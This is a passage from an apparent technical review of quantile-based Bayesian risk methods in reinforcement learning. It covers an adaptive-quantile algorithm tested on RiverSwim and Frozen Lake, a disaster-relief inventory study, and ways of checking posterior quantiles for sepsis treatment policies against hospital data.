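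Levels of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 all produced less regret than posterior sampling. The 0.01 level was only slightly better than 0.1 in the most dangerous version. A run took 253 seconds at level 0.01, 34 seconds at 0.1 and 10 seconds with posterior sampling. Wang and Zhou prove a regret bound for a variant with an added exploration bonus, not for the algorithm they tested.

Another experiment used a one-step problem with ten options whose rewards depend on observed features of each case. A quantile level of 0.1 gave the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. Caution prevented early mistakes but later kept the system from discovering better options.

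Song and colleagues designed their algorithm, AQ-BRMDP (adaptive quantile Bayesian risk MDP), around this reversal. It solves a nested quantile problem each time it updates its policy, and the quantile level differs between state-action pairs and changes over time. At the k-th update, the level is

α_k(s,a) = max{1 − c · r_k(s,a) · ln(2k)/√k, α_min}

Here r_k(s,a) is the number of visits to the pair (s,a), counted as at least one, divided by the average over all pairs. The constant c sets how strong the early caution is. Song and colleagues set the floor α_min to 0.2. The policy changes at random times, on average every 1/(1 − γ) steps.

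On the six-state RiverSwim problem, with c = 5 and γ = 0.9, a run of 4,500 steps has about 450 updates. The quantile level for every state-action pair starts at its floor of 0.2. For an untried action, the level passes 0.5 after about 12 updates, or 110 steps, and ends the run near 0.996. For a pair with an average number of visits, the level would leave the floor only after about 2,900 updates, so it stays at 0.2 for the whole run. The algorithm is therefore cautious about untried actions for only 2% or 3% of the run. It remains cautious about familiar actions, where the posterior is narrow and the level matters little.

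Song and colleagues prove that regret, averaged over true models drawn from the prior, grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. They compare AQ-BRMDP with posterior sampling and with nested quantiles at fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, mostly over 100 runs.

The river has a tiny reward near the start and the main reward at the far end, so a learner has to keep swimming to find the main reward. AQ-BRMDP had less regret than posterior sampling with both six and ten states. In the six-state river, the learner with its level fixed at 0.1 stayed near the start and had the most regret of the fixed-level learners. In the ten-state river, the learners at all three fixed levels stayed near the start, including the one at 0.5, a level that is neither cautious nor optimistic when data are plentiful. Avoiding pessimism was not enough there, and the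 learner needed an incentive to explore.

Their second test adds a deceptive shortcut to Frozen Lake. One move leads closer to the goal with probability 0.3 in one version and 0.1 in the other, and otherwise drops the player into a hole. AQ-BRMDP and all the fixed levels had less regret than posterior sampling, which can draw a model that makes the shortcut look safe. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, and 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3. Song and colleagues don't claim that AQ-BRMDP had less regret than the best fixed level. Without the shortcut, changing c from 5 to 15 lowered the final regret by only 3%, so the exact value of c seems to matter little.

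Every 200 steps, Song and colleagues also estimated the posterior 10% quantile of the current policy's value. AQ-BRMDP generally had the highest quantile in both versions. The quantile depends on the data as well as the policy, because each algorithm's posterior comes from its own experience. Two algorithms with the same policy would have different quantiles if one had gathered more observations along the route. A fairer comparison would evaluate all the policies under one common posterior, or under the true model, which they knew.

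Their runs could also be used to test coverage. In each run, the true value of the current policy at the start could be compared with its estimated 10% quantile, which should exceed the true value in about 10% of runs. With 100 runs the standard error would be three percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious failure. The test would also show whether the quantile is too high more often when a learning system chooses its data based on earlier results than when the data set is fixed.

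### Planning for disaster relief

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) study an agency that stocks a perishable relief item. The agency picks one reordering policy at the start and keeps it, without updating it as new data arrive. The state is the current stock, and at the beginning of each period the agency decides how much more to order. It pays for holding stock, for running out, and for disposing of expired goods. Demand, supply and shelf life all vary, so both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain.

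Given a finite list of possible models, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz look for the policy that needs the smallest budget to cover its expected total cost with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With 20 equally likely models and a 95% probability, the policy may exceed its budget by any amount under one model, possibly the one with the worst famine. Comparing its cost under that model with the cost of a policy chosen by CVaR would show how much the agency is risking.

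They offer faster heuristics as well as a mixed-integer program, and they conclude that the approach can reduce the risk of highly undesirable outcomes. Because the list is finite, the quantile for any given policy has no sampling error, but it is exact only for that list. If experts or several estimation methods supplied the 20 models, the 95% is based on the probabilities those sources assigned. If the list is a sample from a continuous posterior, the agency should evaluate the chosen policy on new models, as Lobo and colleagues later did with separate test sets.

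A relief agency can also check parts of the model against the demand and supply it observes each month. If the models on the list assign very low probability to what happens in several consecutive months, the list is too narrow. The agency will learn this long before it can compare its total costs with the budget.

### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

The true transition model behind hospital records is unknown, so researchers cannot test coverage directly. In Valdettaro and Faisal's sepsis study, the spread-out prior and the sparse prior gave markedly different values, and the posterior alone cannot show which is closer to the truth. Several other checks are possible, but each covers only part of the question.

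The clinicians' treatment policy is the easiest to check because the patients' outcomes are direct evidence of its value. An analyst can fit the model on half the patients, compute the 5% quantile for the clinicians' policy, and compare it with the average outcome in the other half. With 1,000 held-out patients of whom 80% survive, the survival rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the comparison can detect a large error in the model. But one comparison isn't enough to estimate how often a policy's value falls below its quantile.

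Mannor and colleagues estimated how often their error bars held by comparing 250 segments of the catalogue data with the full data. The same design would work for a posterior quantile. An analyst would compute the quantile from each segment and count how often it exceeds the full-data value. This requires a full data set large enough for its value to stand in for the true one, and a hospital usually has too few intensive-care records for that.

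A hospital can instead treat a fitted model as the truth, generate artificial records from it with the same number of patients and the clinicians' usual choices, and run the coverage test on them. For the sepsis problem, the analyst could generate the records from the model fitted with one prior and analyse them with the other. If the 5% quantile exceeded the policy's true value in 30% of the artificial data sets, the hospital would know that its guarantee depends on the choice of prior, which the data cannot settle. The test still assumes that the 752 states capture everything relevant about a patient, because the artificial patients follow the fitted model.

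A new treatment policy is much harder to check than the clinicians' own, because few patients received the treatments it recommends. If the clinicians' choice matches the policy's with probability one half at each of ten decisions, independently, only one patient in 1,024 matches throughout, so 10,000 records contain about ten patients whose outcomes reflect the whole policy. Reweighting the other patients by how likely their treatment was under each policy uses more of the data, but a few patients with enormous weights tend to dominate the result. A posterior over models avoids this problem by combining steps from different patients, but the validity of combining them remains unchecked.

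Held-out data also cannot reveal a bias that affects all the records in the same way. Suppose that half the patients in one recorded state are severely ill, that the records do not include this, and that doctors give a drug only to those patients. The drug raises the recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.5 in severe cases and from 0.9 to 0.95 in mild ones, so everyone should get it. But the recorded recovery rate is 0.5 with the drug and 0.9 without it. With 1,000 untreated patients, the 5% posterior quantile for withholding the drug is about 0.88, far above the true recovery rate of 0.65 if nobody received it. More records of the same kind would move the quantile closer to 0.9. The recovery rate among untreated patients in the held-out half would also be about 0.9, because the same doctors chose treatments in the same way.

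The hospital can reduce this bias by recording severity and adding it to the state, though this creates more states with fewer visits to each. It can remove the bias for a particular choice by assigning the drug at random among patients for whom the doctors consider both options acceptable. Even a small trial with 100 patients in each group would give estimates of both recovery rates with a standard error of about five percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 0.88 and 0.65.
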